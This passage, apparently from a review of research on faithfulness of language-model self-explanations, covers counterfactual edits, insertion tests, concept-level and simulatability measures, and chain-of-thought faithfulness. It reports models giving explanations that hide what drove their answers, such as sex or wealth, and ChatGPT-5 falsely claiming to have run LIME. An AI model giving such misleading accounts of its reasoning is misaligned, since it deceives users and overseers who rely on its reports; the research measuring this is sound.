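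A failed check is less informative than a successful one, because many things can cause a failure. In one of Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' examples, a large Llama model correctly calculated that a box of sweets weighed 16 pounds. When asked to rewrite the problem so that the answer would be 25, it changed the first weight from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22. In a new session, it answered the rewritten problem with 26. Both the edit and the arithmetic in the check were wrong. Madsen and colleagues note that a different prompt or another sample might have produced an edit that passed. A failure shows that one explanation was wrong, but not that the model couldn't have given a right one. Madsen and colleagues still consider it a serious problem if even one natural wording of the request leads to unfaithful explanations, since ordinary users won't try several.

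Madsen and colleagues kept only the inputs that the model had classified correctly, because their request for an edit named the opposite of the correct label. A model that had mistaken a positive review for a negative one would have been asked to make it negative, and could have passed by changing nothing. Their results therefore don't cover the model's mistakes, which Jacovi and Goldberg thought a faithful method must also explain. Later studies avoided the problem by asking for the opposite of the label the model had given.

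### Early results depended on the model and the task

Madsen and colleagues tested Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models on four datasets: film reviews (IMDB), simple synthetic questions about who is where (bAbI), questions about children's stories (MCTest), and pairs of texts where the model judges whether one follows from the other (RTE). No form of explanation was the most faithful across all models and datasets. On film reviews, edits were most faithful for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral, and redactions for the larger Falcon model.

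The best form of explanation also changed with the task. For the largest Llama 2 model (70 billion parameters), edits were faithful only on film reviews, and word lists only on bAbI and RTE. The success on bAbI is unsurprising, since only two words in each text, a person and a place, matter for the answer. Falcon's edits did badly on every task. Small changes to the prompt made little difference for the largest Llama 2 model, so the prompt's wording probably doesn't explain its failures.

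Word lists and redactions gave that model almost the same results. Madsen and colleagues take this as evidence that the "[REDACTED]" marks didn't distort the test, because the model inserts the marks itself when it redacts, so the text should be familiar to it. This is only moderately reassuring, because a model that answered "unknown" whenever it saw several gaps would pass even with a random list of words.

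These models are now several generations old, so their pass rates matter less than the finding that success with one form of explanation on one task doesn't carry over to other forms or tasks.

### Larger models and requests for key words

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, focused on edits and asked what makes them more likely to pass. They tested four Llama 3 models and six Qwen 2.5 models, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, on the film reviews and the e-SNLI sentence pairs from ERASER. Each model wrote edits under three conditions. In the first, it received a direct request for an edit. In the second, it wrote the edit in the same conversation as its original prediction. In the third, it first listed the words that had caused the label and then changed only those. These are some of the pass rates for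 film reviews:

| Model | Direct request | Same conversation | Key words first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3.0% | 6.0% | 3.5% |
| Llama 8B | 79.9% | 96.5% | 93.5% |
| Llama 70B | 82.4% | 96.0% | 89.4% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 16.6% | 9.0% | 11.6% |
| Qwen 7B | 64.8% | 75.4% | 80.9% |
| Qwen 32B | 92.0% | 93.5% | 82.4% |
| Qwen 72B | 94.0% | 84.9% | 82.9% |

Model size had by far the largest effect. Across both tasks, each doubling in size went with a rise of about 12 percentage points. But much of the improvement on film reviews came among the smaller models. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters, more than three doublings, raised Llama's rate by only 2.5 points under a direct request. Size also doesn't help in every model family. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues found that the larger Llama model beat the smaller one on all six datasets, but on an inference task the larger Gemma model passed 23%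 of the time and the smaller one 91%.

Kalyvas and colleagues also measured how much of the original text the edits kept and what share of the changes fell on passages that human annotators had marked as evidence. Listing the key words first gave the best result on each of these measures in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and task. For Qwen 32B on film reviews, the share of changes on marked passages rose from 43% to 60% and the edits became smaller, but the pass rate fell by almost 10 points. The edits looked better to people but were less accurate about the model. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) had warned in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* that efforts to make explanations more plausible could make them less faithful.

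The results of Kalyvas and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that asking for key words first lowers faithfulness. Compared with a direct request, it lowered the pass rate on both tasks for the three largest Qwen models. But it raised the rate in 11 of all 20 combinations, and its average was slightly higher (62.9% against 61.8%), though below the 65.4% average for the same-conversation condition. The safest conclusion is that smaller and more human-like edits aren't reliably more faithful. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues also found mixed effects when they asked for key words first. The Mistral model's pass rate on maths problems rose from zero to over 70%, while a large Llama model's rate on the loan-style decisions fell from 90% to 47%.

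### Valid edits and minimal edits

Replacing "excellent" with "dreadful" may reverse a review's label, but so would rewriting the whole review. To be informative, an edit should be both valid (it changes the answer) and minimal (no smaller edit would change it). Kalyvas and colleagues could measure how much text an edit changed, but not whether a smaller change would have worked, because there are endless ways to edit a review.

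*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using tasks small enough to test every possible input. In one, the model reads a person's age and level of education and predicts whether they earn more than $50,000. The researchers asked the model about all 1,920 combinations of 80 ages and 24 levels of education. This gave them the model's complete decision boundary, the line across which its answer changes. They did the same for house prices and heart disease, using four features each.

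For each valid edit, they measured how far it overshot:

excess distance = d(original, edit) − d(original, nearest input with the other answer)

The distance d is the average change across features, with each change divided by that feature's range. Suppose the model predicts a low income for someone aged 25, and the smallest change that flips the prediction is raising their age to 35. An edit that raises it to 60 is valid but overshoots by 25 years. Ages run from 17 to 96, a range of 79 years, and there are two features, so the excess distance is (25/79)/2 ≈ 0.16.

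That is the average overshoot of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on this task when the prompt asked only for an edit that would change the prediction. All of o3's edits were valid on all three tasks, but its average overshoot was 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. In the house-price task, the model predicts whether a house costs more than $1.5 million. In 46% of the cases where o3 had to turn a "no" into a "yes", it proposed the largest house the data allowed, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. The model would give such a house a high price, but a seller would learn almost nothing from this about why it gave theirs a low one.

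The researchers then asked for the smallest edit that would work and explained how they would measure its size. The edits were now usually too small, and average validity on the income task fell from 97% to 36% across the seven models. About 40% of o3's edits were valid, and those overshot by only 0.01 to 0.02. Even with this prompt, the models found a smallest possible valid edit only 15% of the time on average, and no model exceeded 32% on any task. More capable models did no better overall, whereas Kalyvas and colleagues found an effect of model size for text.

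Mayne and colleagues checked several possible causes:

- *An unstable boundary.* They reworded the income question 50 times for a Llama model. Of the edits that had failed, 91% failed under every wording.
- *Trouble measuring distance.* When the models had to choose the nearest of four houses, reasoning models were right at least 98% of the time, yet their edits had the same problem.
- *No attempt to predict their own answers.* In 30 samples of written reasoning from a DeepSeek model, they found no case where it asked whether an edit would change its own prediction. It reasoned as if someone else's model had made the prediction.

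The last of these seems the most promising explanation, though written reasoning may also be unfaithful. Instructing the DeepSeek model to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21% to 23%, and its predictions were often wrong. Mayne and colleagues point out that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in another session, so there is little reason to expect it to be good at this.

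### Self-explanations compared with computed ones

In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) compared self-explanations with computed explanations on the same kind of prediction. Entity resolution is deciding whether two records describe the same thing, such as whether a "Nikon D850" in one shop's catalogue is the "Nikon D750" in another's. They asked Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B to do this on ten datasets. Each model also scored the importance of every field (such as the product name) or every word, and edited the records to reverse its decision.

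To test the scores, the researchers removed the highest-ranked 10% of fields or words, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and plotted the model's F1 score at each step. They measured faithfulness by the area under this curve. A smaller area means a more faithful ranking, because F1 should fall quickly if the decisive fields or words are removed first.

| | Self-explanations | Computed explanations |
|---|---|---|
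| Area under the curve, fields (lower is better) | 0.15–0.32 | below 0.1 |
| Area under the curve, words (lower is better) | 0.13–0.31 | below 0.1 |
| Share of edits to fields that reverse the decision (higher is better) | 0.63–0.81 | 0.82–1 |

The computed explanations came from three methods designed for entity resolution. LEMON is related to LIME, MINUN searches for a short series of edits that reverses the decision, and CERTA copies values from a third record until the decision reverses. The comparison favours these methods because they run the model on many altered inputs before choosing an explanation. CERTA's edits always passed, but CERTA had already tested them on the model and found that they reversed the decision. A model writing a self-explanation gets one attempt and no feedback. Still, a user who needs an accurate explanation benefits from the extra runs.

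The self-explanations also disagreed with one another. The correlation between a model's rankings of fields under different prompt styles was often between 0 and 0.5 for Claude and Llama, and averaged about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5. On average, at most 5% of the words a model changed in its edit were among those it had ranked as most important. So little overlap suggests that at least one of the two explanations is a poor guide to the prediction, although a word list and an edit can differ and both be accurate, since removing a word isn't the same as replacing it.

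Claude's scores appeared much less faithful when its decision was wrong, except when the prompt included worked examples. People often want explanations for errors, so a real drop would be worrying, but the measure is hard to interpret for wrong decisions. If removing the top-ranked fields corrects the answer, the F1 score goes up and the explanation looks worse, even though those fields mattered.

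Teofili and colleagues also asked the models how they had produced their scores. ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME and quoted its formulas, but in several responses it described the numbers as "illustrative placeholders". The claim was certainly false, because LIME requires running the model many times, which can't happen while it writes a single response. Claude described a rough field-by-field comparison of the two records and made clear that it had not run LIME, while Llama's account changed from one pair of records to the next. These accounts are self-explanations too, so Claude's may be no more accurate than the others.

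Computed explanations take far more computation, since every altered input requires another run of the model. Teofili and colleagues tried using self-explanations as a shortlist. They collected the fields or words that the model ranked highest under three different prompts, then applied the computed methods mainly to those. This approach worked nearly as well as the full methods and used far fewer tokens. Self-explanations can therefore be useful as guesses for another method to check, even when they aren't accurate enough to rely on.

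### What a successful edit shows

An edit that is valid but not minimal can mislead. Suppose again that a model relies mostly on the word "film", which it associates with positive reviews, and associates "movie" with negative ones. Asked for a negative version of the review, it writes "The acting is dreadful, and the movie is slow." The edit is valid because the label changes. Readers will assume that "dreadful" made the difference, when the switch from "film" to "movie" was mostly responsible. If the model had replaced only "excellent", the label might not have changed, which would have shown that something else was supporting it.

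Anyone who knows how to make a film review negative could have written the same edit without ever using the model. Size may therefore improve pass rates without giving a model better information about itself. Larger models are better at identifying which words express sentiment, and their labels probably follow those words more closely. This could explain why Kalyvas and colleagues found that larger models changed more of the passages people had marked. It would also explain why capability didn't help in the tests by Mayne and colleagues, where general knowledge about income isn't enough to predict the exact age at which a particular model changes its answer.

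Having a different model write the edits could separate the two explanations. If those edits reversed the first model's label just as often, the first model's own edits would not be evidence that it has special access to how it works. Training a model to predict its own behaviour doesn't settle whether it has such access either. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes such training and uses the term "self-explanation" without implying that the model introspects.

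Madsen and colleagues note that a model that imitates people well enough, both in labeling a text and in editing one, will pass the check without having any model of itself, and they are willing to call its explanations faithful. This fits the definition of faithfulness, which doesn't require self-knowledge. But edits based on general knowledge will be accurate only when the model behaves as a sensible reader would expect. If it has learned to rely on "film", it will pick the wrong word when it uses general knowledge to explain itself.

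The check also tests the model on an input that the model itself supplies. If it produces the largest house in the data, its answer for that house is easy to guess. The observer test that Mayne, Kang and colleagues used avoids this problem because the related question doesn't come from the explanation.

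## Does a written reason describe how the answer was reached?

In the running example, the free-text reason for the label was "The reviewer admires the acting, and that outweighs the complaint about pace." We can test a highlight by deleting its words from the review, but this reason isn't part of the review, so there is nothing to delete. The words "admires", "outweighs" and "pace" don't even occur there. Free text is useful because it can state how two facts combine or bring in background knowledge, which a highlight can't do. But because free text isn't limited to the review's words, there is no fixed rule for turning the reason into a claim that we can check.

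Most researchers test this by changing the input and checking whether the written reason reflects the change. They have revised the test several times since 2023 as they found faults in it.

### Inserting a word

In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023), Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues proposed the counterfactual test. The tester inserts a word or short phrase into the input and runs the model again. If the label changes but the new explanation contains none of the inserted words, the explanation fails, because those words are the only difference between the two inputs.

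One example comes from e-SNLI, where the model judges whether a hypothesis follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). The text described a man in a black suit playing with a symphony orchestra. For the hypothesis "A tall person in a suit", the model answered "neutral". When researchers changed "a suit" to "a blue suit", it answered "contradiction", which is sensible because the suit is black. But its explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention the color.

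The model tested was T5-base, which is small by current standards, trained on explanations written by people. The inserted words were either proposed by a second model trained for that purpose or random adjectives and adverbs. Together, the two methods found a word that changed the label but that the explanation didn't mention for 31% to 59% of the test inputs, depending on the dataset and how the model was trained. Whether the model had access to its label when it wrote the explanation made no consistent difference.

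These figures, which reach 59%, give the share of inputs for which at least one of many attempted insertions produced a failure, not the share of explanations that were unfaithful. A longer search would have found more failures. The inserted word may also have led the model to rely on a different part of the sentence. If "blue" made it give more weight to "tall", then "A man is not a tall person" would be a strange but accurate explanation. Atanasova and colleagues expect such cases to be rare, and argue that the explanation should mention the insertion anyway, since the label changed only when it was there.

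They also devised a free-text counterpart to sufficiency, in which the tester builds a new input from the explanation alone. The model had justified one neutral label with "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." But given "People are talking" as the text and "They are having a chat" as the hypothesis, it answered that the hypothesis followed from the text. By this test, fewer than 10% of e-SNLI explanations were unfaithful, against 23% to 40% on ComVE, where the model picks which of two sentences violates common sense. The researchers could build a new input for every ComVE example by replacing the sensible sentence with the explanation. They could build one for fewer than half of the e-SNLI examples, because there they relied on explanations that follow set patterns, such as "X is the same as Y".

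### Explanations that copy the input

A model could pass the counterfactual test every time by repeating its whole input as the explanation. That explanation would mention every inserted word without showing which ones mattered. Siegel and colleagues pointed this out in 2024 and concluded that a good explanation must also leave out what made no difference.

They also objected to counting only changes of label. An insertion that moves a label's probability from 49% to 51% can count as relevant, while one that moves it from 1% to 49% doesn't, although its effect is far larger. They measured the effect by the total variation distance (TVD) between the model's probabilities before and after the insertion:

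TVD = ½ Σ |probability after − probability before|, summed over the labels

Suppose inserting "painfully" before "slow" in the film review lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.90 to 0.60 and raises that of "negative" from 0.10 to 0.40. The TVD is ½ × (0.30 + 0.30) = 0.30. The label is still positive, so the original test would not count this insertion.

The correlational counterfactual test (CCT) repeats this for many insertions. Its score is the correlation between the TVD and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word (1 if it does, 0 if not). A positive score means explanations mention influential words more often than uninfluential ones. One insertion that raised the score changed "four horses" to "four joyous horses" in a text whose hypothesis was that the horses were scrawny. The TVD was 0.7, and the new explanation was "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny."

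The two tests can give very different impressions of the same explanations. These are the results for the largest Llama 2 model (70 billion parameters) when it wrote its explanation after its answer. ECQA consists of multiple-choice questions about common sense.

| Dataset | Label-changing words missing from the explanation (lower is better) | CCT (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
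| ECQA | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 |

The ECQA explanations look best on the original test and worst on CCT. They were long and repeated much of the question, so they mentioned most inserted words whether or not those words affected the prediction. The model may have copied this style from the prompt, which contained 20 examples with explanations written by people.

### Counting influence and mention

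Calculating CCT requires the probability of every label, which companies don't always provide for their models. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) therefore proposed phi-CCT in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*. It keeps the correlation but goes back to counting label changes, so it measures how closely whether an inserted word changes the label correlates with whether the explanation mentions that word.

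Suppose we insert 100 words, one at a time. Of these, 20 are influential, the explanations mention 30, and 15 are both:

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Not influential | 15 | 65 | 80 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

phi = (15 × 65 − 5 × 15) / √(20 × 80 × 30 × 70) = 900 / 1,833 ≈ 0.49

The original test uses only the top row and gives 15/20, or 75%. If the explanations had mentioned 30 of the words at random, we would expect them to include 6 of the 20 influential words. The numerator would then be 6 × 56 − 14 × 24 = 0, so phi would be zero.

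Phi-CCT loses little by omitting the probabilities. Across all the models and prompts in the study, it accounted for 92% of the variation in CCT, while the original test accounted for only 9%.

The researchers also proved that a model whose explanations mention words regardless of their influence on its prediction can get a perfect score on the original test, but its expected score on CCT or phi-CCT is no higher than zero. A model therefore can't do well on those two tests by copying the input into its explanation. The researchers acknowledge that it could still improve its score by mentioning only adjectives and adverbs, because testers insert no other kinds of word. Such tricks matter more if developers train models on the test, and Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) have already used a reward derived from phi-CCT in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*.

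### Long explanations and larger models

A 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model scored higher on both CCT and phi-CCT when prompted for concise explanations than for comprehensive ones. This is partly because only a few insertions, 1.4% on ComVE, changed the model's label. Nearly all the inserted words that a long explanation mentions are therefore uninfluential, and mentioning each one lowers the correlation.

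In the invented example, the explanations mentioned 75% of the influential words and about 19% of the others. If those rates stay the same but only 2 words in 100 are influential, phi drops from 0.49 to 0.20, even though the explanations are no worse at distinguishing influential words from the rest.

The 2025 study therefore introduced a measure called F-AUROC that doesn't depend on how common influential words are. The tester requests explanations at five levels of detail, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive". For each level, they plot the share of influential words mentioned against the share of other words mentioned, then calculate the area under the outer boundary of these points. An area of 0.5 means mentions carry no information about influence, and 1 means that at some level of detail, the explanations mention every influential word and no others.

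The researchers applied these measures to 75 models from 13 families, with 20,000 insertions on each of three datasets. Larger models had a higher F-AUROC than smaller ones in the same family, and every measure rose with accuracy on the task. Training models to follow instructions gave control over the length of explanations but didn't clearly make them better at telling influential words from the rest. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) think such tests measure self-consistency, not faithfulness. Their earlier paper, *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, found no relationship between model size and test results among models of 7 to 40 billion parameters.

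Larger models could do better without describing their own reasoning more faithfully, for a reason similar to the one for edits. All three datasets test common sense, and Siegel and colleagues note that on such tasks, an accurate model's real reasons are probably the ones people would find plausible. A capable model could therefore do well by mentioning whatever would matter to a sensible reader.

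In one of their examples, the text describes an older man sweeping the ground while someone enters a building, and the hypothesis is that the man is outdoors. When they changed "building" to "greyish building", the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's answer went from 99.8% "neutral" to 93.8% "entailment". Its explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. Readers wouldn't expect "greyish" to matter, but adding it changed the answer, and the explanation didn't mention it.

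### Changing a whole concept

People usually explain a decision by referring to ideas, such as a candidate's experience, rather than single words. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) tests explanations in terms of such ideas. In its opening example, GPT-3.5 compared two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman with different strengths. Over 100 trials, it preferred the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the applicants' sexes, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. The explanations cited age, traits and skills but never sex.

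To do this systematically, they had GPT-4o list the concepts in each question and write new versions of the question with one concept changed or removed. They then calculated three quantities:

- The influence of a concept is how far the model's answers shift when the concept changes, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of answer probabilities and averaged over the changed versions.
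- The mention rate is the share of explanations implying that the concept affected the answer.
- Faithfulness is the correlation between influence and mention rate across the concepts in a question.

A question may have only three or four concepts, which is too few for a reliable correlation. Matton and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model to all the questions at once, so each question's estimate also uses data from the others.

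They used 30 questions from a dataset designed to reveal social bias. In one of these, a rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, the rich man double-checks the oven temperature, and the question is who is generally incompetent. These are the results for GPT-4o:

| Concept | Influence | Mention rate |
|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 1.00 |
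| What they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| How wealthy they were | 0.64 | 0.00 |

The explanations always mentioned a concept with almost no influence and never mentioned the one that mattered. Faithfulness for this question was −0.34, though with a wide margin of error.

GPT-4o almost always answered that the matter was undetermined, and explained that both men's actions were open to interpretation. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, it often chose the man who asked for help, although his actions were as ambiguous as before. The information about wealth was therefore partly why it had declined to choose. Matton and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which teaches models to avoid potentially harmful answers. The model's caution may well be desirable here, but its explanation gave the wrong reason for it.

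GPT-3.5's explanations had the highest average faithfulness on these questions, at 0.75, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0.62 and GPT-4o at 0.56. The order is uncertain because there were only 30 questions and the 90% intervals overlap widely (0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o). The averages also don't show what the explanations hid. GPT-4o's more often hid the effect of safety training, while GPT-3.5's more often hid social bias, which is arguably worse. Asking the models to avoid stereotypes didn't make their explanations more faithful.

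Scores were lower on 30 medical exam questions, at 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude. In one question, a 19-year-old woman has collapsed at cheerleading practice, and the model has to choose a long-term treatment. Her mental state on arrival influenced Claude's answer most (0.32), but its explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, whose influence was only 0.07, so a doctor checking Claude's reasoning would have concentrated on the wrong evidence.

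### Predicting the model's other answers

All these tests check only whether an explanation mentions something, not whether it describes its effect correctly. An explanation could mention "excellent", claim that the word counted against the film, and still pass. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne and colleagues avoided this problem by having an observer use the explanation to predict the model's answers to related questions. An explanation that got the effect of "excellent" backwards would lead the observer to wrong predictions.

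Their score, normalized simulatability gain (NSG), is the observer's gain in accuracy divided by the largest possible gain. For example, a rise from 0.80 to 0.86 scores 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30. The observer always sees the original question and the model's answer, so the gain measures what the explanation adds.

Most of the related questions came from real data. Mayne and colleagues took records about patients, employees, bank customers and others from six popular datasets and paired each record with another that differed in at most two features. They argue that changing one concept at a time can produce impossible cases. When they applied Matton and colleagues' method to breast cancer records, it produced a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. They generated a seventh dataset, Moral Machines, which consists of dilemmas about self-driving cars with failed brakes.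 They used 1,000 pairs from each dataset, or 7,000 in all.

They averaged the results over five observers. The explanations of all 18 models helped, and this table includes the lowest and highest scores:

| Model | Observer accuracy without explanation | With explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
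| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

NSG rose steadily with size among the Qwen models, but a Gemma model with only 4 billion parameters scored highest overall. Mayne and colleagues suggest that size helps only up to a modest level of capability. Having the model reason for longer made little difference. Explanations helped observers more when the model expressed high rather than low confidence in its answer, although its confidence did not predict whether the answer was correct.

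NSG varied widely between tasks. It was 42.8% for predicting diabetes but only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas. A Gemma model with 12 billion parameters scored −30.4% on the dilemmas, so observers would have predicted its choices better without reading its explanations. This fits Matton and colleagues' finding that models often give misleading explanations on questions about social groups.

NSG is hard to interpret partly because models sometimes answer the same question differently on different runs, so no explanation could make them fully predictable. The researchers ran two models repeatedly and estimated that the highest possible NSG was 78% for the largest Qwen model and 91% for the largest Gemma model. Both scored about 35%, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall.

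The observers' own biases also complicate the result. Without an explanation, one observer predicted a change in 35% of the cases where the model's answer had stayed the same. With an explanation, this fell to 18%. Some of the gain in accuracy may therefore come from explanations that make the original answer sound firm, which corrects the observer's bias without telling it much about the model's reasons. The two strongest observers had less of this bias, and explanations raised their accuracy by only about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others.

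### Explanations that mislead every observer

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predicted wrongly after reading it. Roughly 5% to 15% of explanations met this definition, with rates of 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. The count may include some cases where the observers would have been wrong anyway, since the definition doesn't require that they were right without the explanation.

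In one of these cases, a self-driving car could continue into a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that staying on course is generally preferable to swerving into people. The researchers then swapped the sexes, so that continuing would kill four women and swerving would kill four men. This time GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, although an observer who believed its explanation would have expected it to stay on course again. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same switch after citing a similar principle against taking active measures to harm people.

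Both models chose for the men to die in both versions. This suggests that sex determined their choice, but each model answered each version only once, so we can't tell how consistently it would give the same answer.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a misleading explanation on the income task. It predicted that a white, never-married woman who worked as an executive earned more than $50,000, and gave her occupation as the main reason. It reversed the prediction when the woman was Black and divorced. Its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status, so it left out at least one feature that affected the prediction. We can't tell which from this pair because both features changed at once.

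Despite such cases, the income results as a whole don't suggest that models mainly hide their use of sensitive characteristics. Explanations were more often misleading when education or occupation changed, while changes in race, sex or age made little difference. Mayne and colleagues conclude that most of the unfaithfulness they found comes from the difficulty of describing complicated judgements, not from an effort to conceal bias. They caution that a model with an incentive to hide its reasoning might behave differently.

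### Does a model know more about itself than others do?

An explanation might help observers just because it gives a sensible reason for the answer, in which case it wouldn't matter which model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

In one pair of questions about employees, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a new employee would soon leave. The main reason in GPT-5.2's explanation was how recently she had joined, while the main reason in Claude's was that her pay was low for someone with a degree. In the related question, the employee had a postgraduate education and had been there for three to five years. GPT-5.2 predicted she would stay, and Claude again predicted she would leave. All five observers predicted each model's answer to this question correctly from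 that model's own explanation and wrongly from the other model's.

The average difference was much smaller:

| Model family | NSG with the model's own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

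Self-explanations did better than other models' explanations in every family, by more than chance would explain, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged access to how they make decisions. But explanations from other models provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so an observer can get most of it from any capable model that agrees with the answer.

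Herrewijnen and colleagues argued in July 2026 that a model writes explanations of its own predictions by the same process that produces the predictions, and that it receives no additional information about how it reached them. They added that asking for an explanation may itself change the prediction.

They also consider the usual tests unsuitable for self-explanations. Besides the problems with the tests' assumptions, they note that unnatural inputs can make a model refuse to answer, and that artificially generated inputs may contain patterns that help it pass. They leave out simulatability because they regard it as based on faithfulness and plausibility.

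These criticisms apply more to methods that insert words than to Mayne and colleagues' method, which mostly uses real records. They also estimated the effect of randomness, and in a test with one model, NSG stayed between 26% and 30% across three wordings of the prompt.

If Herrewijnen and colleagues' claim about access means that a self-explanation contains nothing another model couldn't have written, the differences in the table are modest evidence against it. The claim could also mean that a model doesn't observe its own computation. The comparison doesn't settle that, because self-explanations could have an advantage without self-observation. A model that has learned to associate short service with leaving will probably use that association both when it makes a prediction and when it writes a reason. The explanation would then be accurate because it came from the same learned association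 as the prediction. The advantage can't simply come from rereading hidden reasoning, since the Gemma models do none and still had a small advantage.

The comparison also favored the self-explanations in one respect. The researchers reused explanations that the other models had written for their own answers, not for those of the model under test. Mayne and colleagues conclude that self-explanations contain information that nobody could derive from a model's inputs and outputs, but the experiment doesn't establish this, because no outside model had the chance to study those inputs and outputs. In a stronger test, an outside model would see several hundred of GPT-5.2's predictions about employees before explaining the next one. It might detect that GPT-5.2 gives a lot of weight to length of service, and its explanations might then be as useful as GPT-5.2's own.

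Herrewijnen and colleagues would rather people treat self-explanations as arguments to evaluate than as reports of what happened inside the model. They also think self-explanations can be used to put the results of more technical methods into plain language. But they accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so even these uses require some way to measure faithfulness.

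## Does reasoning written before the answer produce the answer?

Reasoning written before an answer can influence it, because a language model produces text one token at a time and computes each token from all the earlier ones. When the model writes "Strong praise, mild complaint. The praise wins, so the label is positive", its input for computing "positive" includes the earlier words.

The written reasoning can also help produce the answer. To add 95, 86, 98, 42, 16, 63, 58 and 34, a model can write down the totals of the pairs (181, 140, 79 and 92), then add those to get 492. Without the written totals, it would have to do the whole sum internally while producing the answer.

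But a model that still has the question can ignore what it has written, unless the answer comes from running the reasoning as a program. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) defines the two extremes. Let e₁ be the question, e₂ the written reasoning, f̂₂ the function by which the model gets its answer, and f₂ the correct final step from the reasoning to the answer:

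- Stepwise reasoning: f̂₂(e₁, e₂) = f₂(e₂) for every question and every reasoning text, so the answer depends only on the reasoning.
- Skip-step reasoning: f̂₂(e₁, e₂) depends only on e₁, so the reasoning makes no difference.

Stepwise and skip-step models look identical in ordinary use, because both can give the right answer after the right reasoning. To tell them apart, a tester has to pair a question with reasoning that doesn't fit it. Suppose we follow the favourable film review with "Mild praise, strong complaint. The complaint wins." A stepwise model will label the review negative, while a skip-step model will label it positive. A real model may depend partly on the question and partly on the reasoning.

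This kind of test measures causal faithfulness, not explanatory faithfulness.

### Biased examples

In 2023, Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman showed that a chain of thought can leave out a factor that changed the answer. In one experiment, they gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples whose choices they had reordered so that the correct one was always (A). In *Unfaithful Explanations in Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, a post about the research, Turpin reports that biasing features like this one lowered accuracy by as much as 36% on average across 13 tasks, even though the models reasoned before answering.

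The reasoning usually supported the biased answer without mentioning the pattern. It could still be plausible, for instance by relying on an ambiguity in the question. In some cases, asking for reasoning made models more susceptible to the bias than asking for the answer directly.

The experimenters knew one real cause of the answers because they had added the bias themselves. They could detect unfaithful reasoning by comparing answers with and without it, instead of working out what each explanation implied. This only works for biases that explanations are very unlikely to mention. Turpin also notes that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, since a model could resist one bias but follow another without mentioning it.

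Turpin suggests that a model may internally guess the answer early on, and that this guess then affects the reasoning it writes, much as a poet may choose the words of a line to suit the rhyme at its end. The influence seems limited, however, because in many of the explanations that reached the biased answer, the reasoning was normal until near the end, when a caveat or mistake changed its direction.

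According to Turpin, the reason for an answer includes both the explanation and whatever led the model to write it. Readers see only the explanation. The pattern in the examples may determine what the explanation says, and the explanation may then lead the model to choose (A). Such reasoning is causally faithful, since changing the text may change the answer, but it doesn't tell readers what drove the prediction.

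### Interfering with the reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, left the questions alone and changed the reasoning. They gave eight multiple-choice tasks to a model with 175 billion parameters and collected 100 chains of thought for each question, with an average length of four sentences. They then ran four tests:

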